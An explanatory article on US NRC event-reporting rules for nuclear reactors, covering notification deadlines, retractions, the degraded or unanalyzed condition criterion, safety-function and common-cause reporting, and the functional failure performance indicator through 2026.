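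Reactor entries also list the NRC staff notified and the reactor's power before the event and at the time of the call, followed by a narrative. The narrative can describe a problem that the power figures don't reveal. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 17, 2013* (2013) includes an entry from the Farley plant in Alabama, where both reactors were at 100 per cent power before and after the event and nothing had visibly gone wrong. The licensee had found that the wiring for some current meters in the control room had no fuses. If a fire caused two particular short circuits at once, a cable could overheat and start a second fire elsewhere, possibly destroying the equipment needed to shut the plant down safely.

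The event time was 16:27, when the licensee concluded that this was an unanalyzed condition. The fault was in the design, so it must have existed before then. The licensee had already taken temporary precautions in the affected areas when it called the NRC about four hours after the event time.

Farley's staff had checked the wiring because of recent telephone reports from other plants, and the entry cites two earlier event notifications by number. The wiring fault had not yet caused a fire at Farley. Plants had failed to learn from one another in this way after the Davis-Besse event in 1977.

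### Updating and retracting a notification

An event notification can change after the NRC publishes it. On 19 March 2026, the licensee of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona declared an unusual event, the lowest class of emergency, because of a leak, and notified the NRC under the one-hour rule. Its staff traced the leak to a failed rubber ring on a filter housing and stopped it by closing valves. After an evaluation, the licensee decided that the leak did not meet the criteria for the reactor coolant system. It partly retracted the notification on 31 March, and the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 02, 2026* (2026) includes the licensee's explanation.

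To retract a notification, the licensee calls the Operations Center again and gives its reasons. There is no deadline, but the NRC expects the call soon after the engineering or management review that led to the decision. If the licensee had reported because it thought equipment was inoperable, it should explain why it changed its mind. It can also withdraw one of the grounds for a report and keep the rest. In the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 13, 2026* (2026), for example, a licensee decided that a condition could not have prevented a safety function after all, but it still had to report that emergency power systems had started.

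The NRC keeps the original text of a retracted event notification on the public record and adds the retraction to it. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 18, 2025* (2025) includes a retracted report from a user of radioactive material in Arkansas, with a warning in capital letters above the original details. But when a licensee cancels a licensee event report (LER) by letter, the NRC removes it from the LER database, although it files the cancellation with the report. Someone who relied only on that database would therefore miss events that licensees had reported and later judged not reportable.

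Further analysis can also make a problem look worse. In September 2010, the reactor supplier GE Hitachi told the NRC that its guidance on control rods rubbing against the fuel channels had not considered earthquakes. The company reported this under a separate rule for defects, and the NRC published the notice in the same format. For a year, GE Hitachi stated in its updates that it had not concluded the problem was reportable. In September 2011, the company found that some rods might not insert fully if an earthquake struck while certain reactors were at reduced pressure. By the end of 2013, the entry contained six dated updates.

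### What a short deadline gains and costs

An early call lets the NRC act before anyone knows how an event will end. In 1999, one commenter proposed requiring eight-hour calls only when the NRC would need to activate its emergency response organisation. The NRC rejected this because it could not tell from the reporting criterion alone when activation would be needed. It had sometimes activated the organisation for events that looked less serious when first reported.

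For less urgent events, the case for a deadline of a few hours is weaker. The NRC justifies the eight-hour limit by saying it may need to start an inspection within about a day, but deciding whether to inspect can take longer. After an event at the Clinton plant in Illinois on 14 November 2025, NRC staff first evaluated whether to send a special inspection team in a document dated 20 November, according to the NRC's *MD 8.3 Evaluation Decision Documentation for Reactive Inspection* (2025). Staff may have begun asking questions much earlier, and one case does not show that the NRC could have waited days for the call. The benefit to the public is clearer, since anyone could read about the Catawba condition the next day, about two months before the LER was due.

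The main drawback is that the first account is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. A licensee with eight hours to report can usually say what its staff found and what they have done about it, but may not know the cause or whether the equipment would really have failed. If it waits until it is sure, it may miss the deadline, so some retractions are inevitable. They take staff time at the plant and at the NRC, but a low retraction rate could mean that licensees were not reporting doubtful cases. Making the call can also distract staff from the emergency. The NRC tells licensees to stabilise the plant first, and it chose one hour as the shortest deadline partly so that reporting would not interfere with the first critical minutes of an accident.

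Reporting can also create bad incentives. A commenter on the 1999 proposal warned that licensees might disable safety systems during maintenance if they had to report every accidental start. The NRC still wanted the reports for its estimates of equipment reliability. It dropped the immediate call for most accidental starts and let licensees report them by telephone within 60 days instead of writing an LER, which it said would reduce the temptation to disable the systems.

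Other commenters feared that reports of accidental starts would alarm the public about minor events. The NRC replied that licensees had been reporting these starts since 1983, that it knew of no undue alarm as a result, and that the commenters had given no examples.

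## The degraded or unanalyzed condition criterion, 1983 to 2001

The criterion for a degraded or unanalyzed condition requires a telephone call within eight hours and an LER. Its first part covers a plant whose condition, "including its principal safety barriers", is "seriously degraded". Its second part covers a plant in an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety".

The 1983 version was broader. The table shows the four clauses in the LER rule that Heltemes sent for printing, and what the NRC did with each when it rewrote the rule in 2000.

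| Clause in the 1983 rule | Threshold in the wording | Outcome in the 2000 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The plant, including its principal safety barriers, is seriously degraded | "seriously" | Kept |
| The plant is in an unanalyzed condition that significantly compromises its safety | "significantly" | Kept, with "degrades" in place of "compromises" |
| The plant is outside its design basis | None | Deleted |
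| The plant is in a condition that its operating and emergency procedures do not cover | None | Deleted |

The NRC kept the clauses that applied only above some level of seriousness and deleted the others. Most of the dispute was about the design-basis clause.

### What "seriously degraded" and "unanalyzed" mean

The rule does not define "seriously degraded". The NRC staff's guidance on event reporting, NUREG-1022, applies the phrase to material problems, such as corrosion, that abnormally weaken a barrier or put it under abnormal stress. If the licensee has to take corrective action to restore the barrier, that can be a sign of abnormal degradation. Abnormal stress can come from a sudden change in plant conditions, even if inspectors find no damage afterwards.

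"Unanalyzed" refers to the plant's safety analysis, the calculations that show it can withstand its design-basis accidents. These calculations assume the plant starts in certain states, so if it is in some other state, nobody has shown that it would survive those accidents.

Taken literally, the criterion would cover routine conditions at most plants. The NRC noted in its 1983 explanation of the rule that some safety equipment may be out of service at any time for testing, maintenance or repair. A trivial failure and a small mistake in a routine test could disable two unrelated components at once, a combination the safety analysis may never have covered. "Technically, this is an unanalyzed condition", the NRC wrote, but licensees should report it only if the components were functionally related or the combination significantly compromised safety.

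The explanation also excluded minor variations in individual parameters and problems with single pieces of equipment. The failed pump in train A would therefore not meet this criterion by itself. If the operators found that a valve in train B had also failed, the two faults would be functionally related, because both affect decay heat removal.

Licensees could use engineering judgment and experience to decide whether an unanalyzed condition existed. Several commenters wanted the rule to state that the NRC would use similar judgment when enforcing it. The NRC did not add this statement, but in the July 1983 notice adding section 50.73 to the Code of Federal Regulations, it accepted that judgment implied "a reasonable range of interpretation" and that enforcement would have to be flexible. It balanced this freedom with its policy that licensees should report when in doubt.

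A February 1994 draft of the NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* acknowledged that licensees had not applied the reporting threshold consistently, and cited a 1990 survey and later workshops as evidence that they needed more guidance. The draft also said that some organisations compared plants by the number of reports they filed, without considering how serious the events were, and that such counts had come up in hearings on whether utilities had acted prudently. The NRC feared that licensees would respond by reporting less.

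### Failed fuel, corroded flanges and a false alarm

The NRC's guidance explains "seriously degraded" mainly through cases. The second revision of *Event Reporting Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, published in October 2000, describes three cases. *Event Report Guidelines*, a 2024 supplement to the third revision, repeats them with some changes.

One case concerns a pressurized-water reactor with 157 fuel assemblies, or bundles of fuel rods. Radioactivity in the coolant suggested that 6 to 12 rods had failed during the first months of operation. At the end of the operating cycle, the coolant averaged 0.025 microcuries per millilitre of iodine-131, a fission product. After shutdown, the level rose to 11.45 microcuries per millilitre, more than 450 times as high. Inspections then found holes through the cladding of about 300 rods, and at least one failed rod in 136 of the 157 assemblies.

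Most of the holes were pinhole-sized. Metal debris from repairs during the previous refuelling outage had lodged near the bottom of the assemblies and slowly rubbed through the cladding. The licensee had to report the failures because they were widespread and far more numerous than expected. The guidance allows for some leaking fuel rods, so a single pinhole would not have required a report. It also lists unexpected causes as a separate ground for reporting cladding failures, and debris left by a repair would probably qualify.

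In another case, a licensee found leaks at six flanges where the mechanisms that move the control rods join the reactor vessel. One flange was pitted and eroded. When workers removed the ring of nuts beneath it, they found that about 50 per cent of one half of the ring had corroded away, and that two of the four bolt holes in that half no longer gripped their bolts. The leaks started because the gaskets between the flanges had deteriorated with age.

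The licensee had to report this, even without evidence that the flange was about to break, because the coolant boundary had a material defect that was unacceptable under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for inspecting plant components. The case also helps explain an exclusion in the 2024 supplement, under which licensees need not report failures from normal and expected wear, such as wear that their maintenance programme treats as acceptable. Gaskets wear out at every plant, but here the damage had spread to the metal parts holding the joint together.

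The third case began during a cold shutdown, when staff tested for leaking fuel by sipping, a method that detects fission products escaping from the fuel. They had confirmed four leaks and suspected another 12, but had tested the suspected ones only once. The licensee notified the NRC because the damage seemed widespread, and asked the fuel supplier for help. Further tests showed that none of the 12 was leaking. Fission products trapped in crud, a layer of deposits on the fuel, had caused the abnormal readings.

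The remaining four leaks did not amount to serious degradation, so the licensee retracted its notification. The NRC described this as appropriate in 2000. Under the 2024 supplement, which generally counts such a condition as discovered only once the evaluation is complete, the licensee would not have had to notify the NRC. Both versions lead to the same conclusion about the fuel, but under the earlier one the NRC would have known about the possible problem while the tests were still going on.

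### From adjectives to measured limits

The 1983 explanation listed several other kinds of barrier damage, often in general terms. Licensees had to report "significant" welding or material defects, "serious" temperature or pressure transients, and cracks with "safety relevance". By 2000, the guidance had replaced much of this language with engineering limits.

For welds and materials, licensees could apply the engineers' code. For pressure transients at low temperature, they could check whether the plant had crossed the pressure and temperature limits that protect the reactor vessel from fracture. The guidance also gave two tests for steam generator tubes, the thin tubes that separate the radioactive coolant from the water that turns to steam:

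- The tubes must keep a safety margin of 3.0 against bursting during normal operation at full power, and 1.4 during the most demanding design-basis accident combined with an earthquake.
- In an accident other than a tube rupture, they must not leak more than the safety analysis assumed, typically one gallon a minute for each steam generator.

A tube that fails either test is seriously degraded. A tube can be worn enough to need repair without being seriously degraded, according to the NRC supplement, which refers to the limits in each plant's technical specifications.

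The containment also has a numerical limit, based on the total leakage the licensee finds before making repairs. Where a pipe passes through the containment wall, it may have one valve inside and another outside. The licensee counts only the smaller of the two valves' leak rates, because gas has to pass through both to escape. A badly leaking inner valve may therefore add very little to the total if the outer valve is tight.

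These limits left less room for argument, but the guidance never set a number for fuel failures, so the meaning of "expected values" still depends on what the licensee expected.

### Gas pockets, missing fire barriers and a mislabelled joint

Unanalyzed conditions are harder to measure because they can involve almost any combination of equipment. The main example in the 1983 explanation was voids, which are pockets of gas or steam in pipes that should be full of water. A licensee did not have to report small voids that an earlier analysis had shown to be harmless. It did have to report voids that could stop the coolant from removing heat from the core, especially when the coolant was circulating naturally, without pumps, and voids in instrument lines if they produced false readings that could mislead the operators about the state of the plant.

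The 2000 guidance roughly indicated how serious such a condition had to be. Its examples were generally about as serious as losing a required safety function. For instance, voids that blocked heat removal would have much the same effect as a fault that disabled the auxiliary feedwater system.

Plants separate the redundant trains that can safely shut down the reactor so that one fire cannot disable them all. If fire barriers are missing and the trains lack the required separation, the licensee must report the condition even if no fire has broken out. The licensee does not have to report missing protective wrap on one train under this criterion if another train, in a different fire area, still has the required separation, because one fire would still leave a working train. This applies even if the licensee had committed to installing the wrap, though the broken commitment may matter under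 other rules.

The wiring fault at Farley was reportable for a similar reason, because one fire could have led to a second elsewhere.

The 2000 guidance also listed, as an example of a reportable condition, the discovery that a system did not meet the single-failure criterion when it was required to. The 2024 supplement changed this example to a system that "would have failed to meet its safety function". Suppose both auxiliary feedwater trains depend on one electrical switch that the designers overlooked. The system does not meet the criterion, so the 2000 example clearly applies. Under the 2024 wording, a licensee could argue that it need not report the condition because the switch was working and the system would have done its job.

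The 1994 draft describes a maintenance mistake that created an apparent unanalyzed condition. A plant had taken train B of its essential service water system, which supplies cooling water, out of service for maintenance. Because of a labelling error, technicians who meant to loosen a pipe joint in train B loosened the matching joint in train A. Water leaked out, and the licensee declared both trains inoperable. It notified the NRC of an unanalyzed condition that significantly compromised safety.

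Engineers later concluded that the leak was insignificant and that the joint would have stayed in place during a design-basis earthquake. Train A could still have performed its function, so the event was not reportable. The licensee submitted a voluntary LER anyway. This was sensible, because a labelling error that sends technicians to the wrong train is worth knowing about even when the equipment still works.

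### The clause on conditions outside the design basis

Under the 1983 rule, a licensee also had to report if the plant was "outside the design basis". The design basis contains many specific values, and failing to meet one does not necessarily make the plant unsafe.

Suppose the design basis requires each auxiliary feedwater pump to deliver 400 gallons a minute, although 350 would be enough to remove the decay heat. A licensee that measured 395 gallons a minute would be outside the design basis but would still have almost all of its safety margin. The NRC explained in 1983 that minor variations were not supposed to count, but the clause had no qualifier such as "significantly". A cautious licensee that followed the text would have reported the pump.

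The procedures clause had the same weakness. The 1994 draft called the Three Mile Island accident a straightforward example of a condition that a plant's procedures did not cover, but an event that serious would also have been reportable under other criteria.

The draft tried to clarify the design-basis clause with examples. Licensees should report design errors that left an emergency cooling system unable to meet the single-failure criterion, and safety trains that had been unable to perform their function for an extended period. They did not have to use this clause for equipment that was considered inoperable only because a test was late.

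The draft also noted that licensees sometimes needed further analysis to determine whether they were outside the design basis. At one plant, staff found that some parts connected to a nitrogen supply were made of a material unsuitable for high temperatures. The nitrogen was needed to operate valves that reduce the reactor's pressure in an emergency, and the plant's safety documents required a 100-day supply. If the parts failed after an accident, the nitrogen might leak away. The licensee notified the NRC that the plant was outside its design basis, then calculated that the system could compensate for the largest possible leak, and retracted the notification.

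Some in the industry thought the attempted clarification had made things worse. In a letter in the NRC's files about an earlier or later version of the proposed guidance, one commenter argued that the guidance lowered the reporting threshold and broadened the meaning of "design basis". The commenter accepted that this would probably make reporting more consistent, but expected significant events to become harder to spot among reports of conditions that had no effect on safety.

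The NRC finished the revision in January 1998. *Event Reporting Guidelines* (Allison, Harper and colleagues, 1998) combined the guidance on telephone and written reports in one document and replaced the original 1983 guidance and its two supplements. This first revision could not solve the underlying problem because it did not change the regulation. It still used the design-basis clause for important faults, including missing fire barriers and an emergency diesel generator without earthquake restraints. Two months later, the NRC (1998) acknowledged "some confusion and controversy" over what the clause covered and planned to change the rule.

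### Why the NRC deleted the clause

The NRC staff's solution was to base reporting on how a departure from the design basis had affected the plant. Travers (1999), in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, proposed removing the clause and relying mainly on existing criteria. Licensees would still report a departure if it seriously degraded a barrier, left a system unable to perform its safety function, or disabled one train for longer than the technical specifications allowed. They would also report an unanalyzed condition that significantly affected safety.

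Under the 1998 guidance, the licensee had to report the diesel generator's missing earthquake restraints because the plant was outside its design basis. In the 2000 guidance, the NRC crossed out that reason and wrote instead that the generator had been inoperable for longer than the technical specifications allowed. It also moved the missing fire barriers to the unanalyzed-condition clause. Both faults remained reportable, but a pump that still worked at slightly below its design flow would generally not be reportable.

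The staff recognised that the public might think the NRC was giving up reports it needed. They had reviewed a sample of earlier reports and believed the other criteria would cover all the significant events, but they invited anyone who disagreed to submit examples. A second paper with the same main title, *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (Travers, 2000), recommended the deletion because the clause sometimes produced reports with little safety significance. The NRC also dropped the procedures clause, which the staff said added no worthwhile reports to those the agency would receive anyway.

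Even reports of small deviations could be useful in large numbers. In November 2000, a month after the NRC published the new rule, *Causes and Significance of Design-Based Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Lloyd, Boardman and Pullani, 2000) used reported design-basis problems to study trends across the industry. One incorrect value in a plant's records may mean little, but many similar errors could point to a wider problem with how licensees track their designs. By deleting the clause, the NRC probably gave up some of this information in return for fewer trivial reports.

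The NRC nearly dropped the unanalyzed-condition clause as well. Early drafts of the 1999 proposal removed it because the staff thought other criteria would cover every worthwhile report, and the NRC's outside committee of reactor safety experts agreed. The staff then found some significant events that met none of the other criteria, and restored the clause. This suggests that even specialists who know a set of rules can miss gaps in it, which is a good reason to keep a general provision.

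In a 1999 vote on the proposal, one commissioner warned that the terms "significant" and "seriously degraded" would continue to cause problems of interpretation despite the examples (NRC, 1999).

### The rejected criterion for degraded components

The 1999 proposal also contained a new LER criterion, which would have required licensees to report a component if its ability to perform its safety function was "significantly degraded" and the same condition could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant. The NRC wanted to keep receiving reports of design problems that might be widespread, even if they had not yet disabled a train.

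Suppose a test shows that the train A pump still runs, but that the wrong lubricant is wearing out its bearings. Several other pumps use the same lubricant. No pump has failed, and all the trains might still work if needed. The proposed criterion would probably have required the licensee to report the problem at this stage.

Most commenters strongly objected. As the NRC summarised their letters in its final rule, they had four main arguments:

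- The other criteria would already cover any significant event.
- Licensees would interpret "significantly degraded" and "could reasonably be expected" in widely different ways.
- Staff would have to check every failure of a single component to see whether it was reportable.
- The NRC had set out to reduce unnecessary reporting, but this criterion would add many reports on events with little effect on safety or risk.

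The workload objection was especially strong. Plants contain many similar valves, pumps and relays, and parts wear out all the time. To decide whether one worn relay was reportable, an engineer would have had to consider how badly it had deteriorated and whether others were likely to deteriorate the same way.

In practice, the NRC replaced the test for degraded components, though it said it had "retained, but modified" the criterion. The final rule applies when a single cause could have prevented a safety function in two or more trains or channels in different systems. A channel is one of several redundant sets of instruments or controls. The rule excludes normal and expected wear, as well as shared dependencies that are a natural or expected result of the approved plant design.

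The NRC rejected the argument that the existing criteria were enough, and the new criterion covered the gaps they left. One existing criterion covered faults that could prevent a system from performing its safety function, but it might not apply if the affected trains belonged to different systems. Another covered a common cause that disabled independent trains, but some trains in different systems are not independent in the plant's safety analysis, and a shared fault might not have made both trains inoperable.

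The NRC largely accommodated the critics on the other points. Licensees would not have to check every component failure, and they already knew the phrase "could have prevented" from an existing criterion. The NRC expected the new criterion to produce fewer reports than the design-basis clause had.

In the lubricant example, the licensee would now have to judge whether the wear could have stopped pumps in at least two different systems from performing their functions. If the wear was noticeable but still far from that point, this criterion would not apply. The new rule was clearer and less burdensome, but the NRC lost some early warnings about components that were deteriorating together and were still far from failing.

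### How the NRC drew the line

The 2001 criterion covers the whole plant, so it can apply to faults that nobody thought to list, such as the particular combination of short circuits at Farley. The words "seriously" and "significantly" set a threshold that excludes the routine faults the criterion would otherwise include.

The NRC relied on examples to explain what those words meant. In 1999, Travers planned to define "significant" through five examples for unanalyzed conditions and six for the proposed component criterion. The most useful examples come in pairs that differ in one important respect. For instance, protection is missing in both fire-barrier cases, but the trains lack the required separation only in the reportable case. A licensee with a different kind of barrier can apply the same reasoning.

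The guidance also lists things that licensees need not report, so that they don't have to argue about the same minor cases repeatedly. The exclusion for a void that engineers have analysed and found harmless is fairly narrow. The exclusion for "normal and expected wear" is riskier because it depends on what the licensee expects. If a maintenance programme wrongly accepts a harmful kind of wear, that error may leave the wear unreported as well as unrepaired.

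The NRC can revise examples in guidance more easily than a regulation, as the changes to the fuel-testing and single-failure cases show. This lets it correct a threshold that produces too many or too few reports, but such revisions can also change what licensees report without changing the text of the rule.

An exact definition would not necessarily have worked better. The regulations define "design basis" much more precisely than "significantly", yet the NRC deleted the design-basis clause and kept the clause that used "significantly". A licensee could measure exactly how far a pump's flow was below its design value and still learn very little about whether the plant was less safe.

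## Reports of safety functions that could have failed, 1983 to 2026

Another criterion from the 1983 rules applies to safety systems, and it can require a report when all three barriers are sound. A licensee must report anything that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of equipment needed for one of four purposes:

- to shut down the reactor and keep it safely shut down
- to remove residual heat, which is another name for decay heat
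- to control the release of radioactive material
- to mitigate the consequences of an accident

This criterion requires the licensee to judge what the system would have done if the plant had needed it, even if the plant never did.

The cause can be a broken part, a human error, or a mistake in design, analysis, construction or procedures. The NRC guidelines treat the operator as a component of any system that depends on someone taking action, so a failure to act can also be reportable. Even a brief loss is reportable. Before one plant's first startup, technicians testing train A of the reactor protection system changed a switch setting in train B. With both trains on that setting, the detectors that monitor the core at very low power stopped working. The technicians put the switch back immediately, but the licensee still had to report the event.

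Under an exception to the rule, a licensee does not have to report the failure of an individual component if redundant equipment in the same system was operable and available to perform the safety function.

### One train out for maintenance

Suppose mechanics take train A of the auxiliary feedwater system out of service for planned maintenance, as the technical specifications allow. The licensee does not have to report this, because train B can still remove the decay heat. The next day, operators test the pump in train B and it does not start. Neither train can now deliver water, so the licensee must telephone the NRC within eight hours and later file an LER, even though the normal feedwater supply was running the whole time and the plant did not need the backup.

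If train A had been available, the failure in train B would have been a single failure, which plants do not have to report under this criterion. So whether a plant must report a fault can depend on equipment that the fault did not affect.

The NRC guidelines describe a similar case during refuelling, when one of two emergency diesel generators was out for maintenance and the other failed its test. The licensee had to report the loss of on-site emergency power. A working supply from the outside grid would not have removed this requirement, because redundant equipment counts only if it belongs to the same system. Without that restriction, a licensee could avoid reporting the loss of almost any system by citing another one.

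In another of the guidelines' cases, a plant did need the equipment meant to limit pressure in its reactor coolant system. The equipment did not operate, and the pressure exceeded its limits twice during a startup. One train was out for maintenance, staff had isolated a pressure sensor, and a part had failed in the other train's circuit. The licensee would have had to report these faults even if it had found them a day before the startup, when it could still have fixed them.

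### Design errors and wrong procedures

Suppose both auxiliary feedwater trains pass every test, but an engineer discovers a design error. In an accident, the voltage would drop far enough to trip both pump motors. Neither pump has ever failed, and the tests could not have revealed the problem because staff tested the pumps at normal voltage. The licensee must report the error because the system could not have worked in the accident conditions it was designed for.

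The NRC guidelines tell licensees to report harmful interactions between systems that they find in routine work. Licensees do not have to start a special design study to look for more.

When a maintenance mistake is found, the licensee may also have to consider what would have happened if it had not been. In the earlier lubricant example, both pumps already contained the wrong lubricant, but the guidelines also consider a plant where only the first pump does. If the procedure required a test of that pump before anyone serviced the second, and the test clearly exposed the mistake, the licensee does not have to report it. The error is reportable if the procedure itself specified the wrong lubricant and the licensee discovered this only when the first pump failed in use, because the mechanics would eventually have put the same lubricant in the second pump.

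The table applies these rules, and the separate rule on common causes, to the auxiliary feedwater system.

| Situation | Could a safety function have failed? | Is it a reportable common-cause failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Train A is out for planned maintenance and train B works | No | No |
| Train A is out for planned maintenance and train B fails a test | Yes | No |
| A design error would stop both pumps in an accident | Yes | Yes |
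| The procedure specifies the wrong lubricant, but mechanics have used it only in train A, which fails in use | Yes | No, because train B still works |
| The plant has a third train that can do the job alone, and one cause disables the other two | No | Yes |

### Failures with a common cause

The common-cause criterion applies when a single cause makes two independent trains in one system inoperable, or at least one independent train in each of several systems. It requires an LER but no telephone call. The trains must have been inoperable at the same time, even if the licensee discovered the problems at different times.

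In one case from the NRC guidelines, an emergency service water pump could not deliver enough flow because barnacles and other marine animals had grown on it. Three days later, staff found the same problem in a second pump. The licensee had to report the problem because a single cause had disabled two independent trains. Recorded only as separate entries in a maintenance log, the two failures could have looked like a coincidence.

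In another case, one main steam isolation valve did not close properly in a monthly test. These valves shut off the pipes that carry steam out of the containment. The licensee shut down both reactors at the site from full power and inspected the smaller valves that controlled all 16 main steam isolation valves. Every smaller valve was damaged and had a hardened, sticky substance inside. Staff then opened some spare valves from the warehouse and found that the lubricant in those had dried out too. Since the spares had never been in service, this pointed to the lubricant itself as the cause. The event met both criteria.

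A licensee can miss a common cause by judging each failure separately. In an event that the NRC described to the industry in 1985, a control rod stuck during a test with the reactor at power. Further tests found three more rods that would not insert and 11 that hesitated before inserting. The licensee treated each as a random single failure and concluded that none was reportable. Later analysis traced the failures to oil contamination in the compressed air supply. According to the guidelines, one stuck rod may not create reasonable doubt about the others, but several do, even before anyone knows why they stuck. If licensees could wait until they had found the cause, they would take longest to report the failures that are hardest to explain.

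### How sure the licensee must be

Almost any pump could fail, so the phrase "could have" needs a limit. Under the NRC guidelines, it applies only when there is a reasonable expectation that the fault would have prevented the safety function. The guidelines also contain older phrases, including "would have", "alone could have" and "reasonable doubt", and licensees are to apply the same standard to all of them.

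In practice, the answer usually depends on whether the system is operable under the technical specifications. The licensee must report if three conditions are met:

1. The system is inoperable at a time when the technical specifications require it.
2. The reason is an error, an equipment failure or some other deficiency, and not just planned maintenance.
3. No redundant equipment in the same system is operable.

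Equipment that is degraded but still operable does not meet this criterion, though the distinction can be fine. During an annual inspection of one emergency diesel generator, staff found damaged bearing surfaces and a small crack, and the second generator had similar problems. Both might well have started, but the licensee had to report the condition because there was reasonable doubt that either would have kept running under load for as long as needed in an accident.

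Tying the report to operability is practical because operators must already decide quickly whether equipment is operable, to know how long the plant may keep running. But it also means that an engineer who concludes that a worn bearing is "degraded but operable" can make the report unnecessary.

The criterion covers only safety-related equipment that the technical specifications require and that the plant relies on to mitigate accidents, so which failures are reportable varies somewhat between plants. For example, some boiling-water reactors use reactor core isolation cooling, a single-train system, to add water to the core. Its failure is reportable under this criterion if the plant's safety analysis relies on it for a certain control rod accident and the technical specifications include it, but not if the analysis does not rely on it.

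Single-train systems have no redundant equipment, so the exception for individual components does not apply to them. The guidelines' main example is high-pressure coolant injection, another system at boiling-water reactors. One licensee was preparing to test this system when staff found that its flow controller did not work. The technical specifications allowed the plant to run for seven days without the system, as long as several other cooling systems stayed operable. The licensee still had to report the loss, and it called the NRC within 28 minutes. A plant with several single-train systems may therefore file more of these reports than a plant with two trains in each system, even if its equipment is just as reliable.

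### When later analysis supports a retraction

Under the NRC guidelines, a licensee that retracts a notification should explain why it believes the system never lost its function. A quick repair is not a reason to retract, because the system still could not perform its function before the repair.

Suppose engineers find that the pump in train B did not start because a technician had connected a test device wrongly. The licensee could reasonably retract its notification, because the device affected only the test and a real signal would have started the pump. If the engineers instead find that a worn contact kept the pump from starting about one time in four, a retraction would be hard to justify. The pump would probably have started in an emergency, but operators could not have relied on it.

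### The third revision of the guidelines

The NRC published the third revision of NUREG-1022 in January 2013, more than 12 years after the second. It explained that ambiguities in the second revision had made it hard to settle several reporting questions quickly.

The guidelines record one such disagreement, under the criterion for safety systems that start unexpectedly. An electrical fault at a boiling-water reactor stopped the two pumps that recirculate water through the core. The operators then shut down the reactor by hand, as a written procedure required. The licensee notified the NRC, then retracted the notification because it believed the event was not reportable. NRC staff reviewed the case and disagreed, because the operators had followed the procedure only in response to the pumps stopping, so the shutdown was not part of a planned sequence. After further discussion, the two sides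 agreed that the event was reportable.

The industry took part in the revision through its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). In June 2010 the NRC attached a markup by NEI (2010) to the summary of a meeting about the guidelines. An industry team had edited the whole second revision, added comments to justify its changes, and headed the result "Rev. 3 – Draft A". In its own draft, published for comment in September 2011, the NRC described the changes simply as clarification. It admitted in the final version that the old guidance had been ambiguous.

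To settle the disputed points, the NRC staff looked first at the text of the regulation, then at the explanations the agency had published with it, and only then at other guidance. As a result, a licensee could not defend a reading just because the industry had long used it, and an inspector could not add a requirement that the rule did not support.

The final text on safety functions is a compromise between the two sides. It excludes planned maintenance, equipment that is degraded but operable, and cases where the technical specifications require operators to declare equipment inoperable only because of an assumed additional random failure. Without that last exclusion, licensees would have to report systems that nothing had disabled. But licensees must still report the loss of a single-train system, and they cannot skip a report on the grounds that a different system could have done the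 same job.

### The functional failure indicator

Since April 2000, the NRC has assessed plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspections with numerical performance indicators. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, recalls that the previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and hard to follow. One of the performance indicators, Safety System Functional Failures, counts events that meet the counterfactual criterion.

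Licensees submit their figures every quarter, according to the NRC's *PI Summary*. Under an NRC inspection procedure, inspectors check these figures by counting the failures reported under the safety-function paragraph of the LER rule and comparing the total with the licensee's. The count therefore depends on LERs, not telephone notifications. If a licensee retracts a notification and never files an LER, the event should not appear in the indicator. Nor should a common-cause failure that left enough equipment working to perform the safety function.

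The indicator counts every fault equally, whether it lasted an hour or a year. The NRC calculates the risk from such events separately.

NEI publishes the detailed instructions for calculating the indicators. Its *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) acknowledges that an NEI task force originally wrote them with NRC staff and that many utilities took part. The plants' owners therefore help write the rules for scoring their plants. Their involvement is useful because they know which data they can collect reliably, but it also gives them a say in what counts as a failure.

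The NRC rates indicators and inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. It enters these results in a table called the Action Matrix, which determines how closely it oversees the plant. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) describes how this worked before the latest changes. A plant with only green results stayed in the first column. One or two white results moved it to the second column and led to an extra inspection. Three white results in the same area of performance, or a single yellow one, moved it to the third column, labelled "degraded performance", where the extra inspection was larger. The NRC charges licensees for inspectors' time, so worse results also cost them money.

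### What changed in 2026

In June 2025, Gavrilas announced a review of all the NRC's indicators, the first on that scale since 2006, and planned to develop new ones that covered more of each plant's performance. The staff abandoned the complete revision soon after starting. Industry representatives had told them that the NRC already had access to enough plant data without new indicators, and King reported in February 2026 that a complete revision would not bring the expected benefits. The staff planned to review the existing indicators one at a time instead.

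The functional failure indicator is still in place. NEI asked the NRC to eliminate two other indicators, one for reactor trips with complications and one for the reliability and availability of important safety systems. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) reports that the NRC acknowledged both requests at a meeting in April.

In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that several white results would no longer add up to move a plant into the third column, "degraded performance" (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). A white functional failure indicator can still lead to extra oversight, but it can no longer move a plant with two other white results into that column. The staff also planned to end the separate inspection that verified indicators and move its main elements into other inspections from July 2026, as part of a wider cut in inspection.

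### Whether the score discourages reports

When a licensee reports a weakness to the NRC in an LER, that report also worsens the plant's score. A licensee that looks hard for design errors may find more functional failures than one that does not look. Licensees also make many of the judgments that decide whether an event counts, such as whether a pump was operable and whether the other train was available. In 1994, before the indicator existed, the NRC warned that comparing plants by their number of reports could lead licensees to report less.

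The evidence that the indicator changed reporting is indirect. King found that the average number of indicators worse than green fell by 86 per cent between 2000–2014 and 2015–2024. All the indicators worse than green in the second period involved plant transients (disturbances such as reactor trips), which implies that no plant exceeded the functional failure threshold in those ten years. One more LER therefore probably made little practical difference to most licensees, so they had less reason to avoid filing one. But the indicator would also have stayed green if plants near the threshold had resolved doubtful cases in their own favour.

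Inspections offer some reassurance about the indicators. According to King, very few led to violations or findings about them, and these mostly concerned the checking and reporting of data. Few errors changed an indicator's colour enough to affect a plant's place in the Action Matrix. This evidence is weaker for functional failures. Inspectors compared the licensee's count with its LERs, so they could catch an LER that was missing from the count but not an event that the licensee had wrongly decided not to report. Other inspections might have caught such an event.

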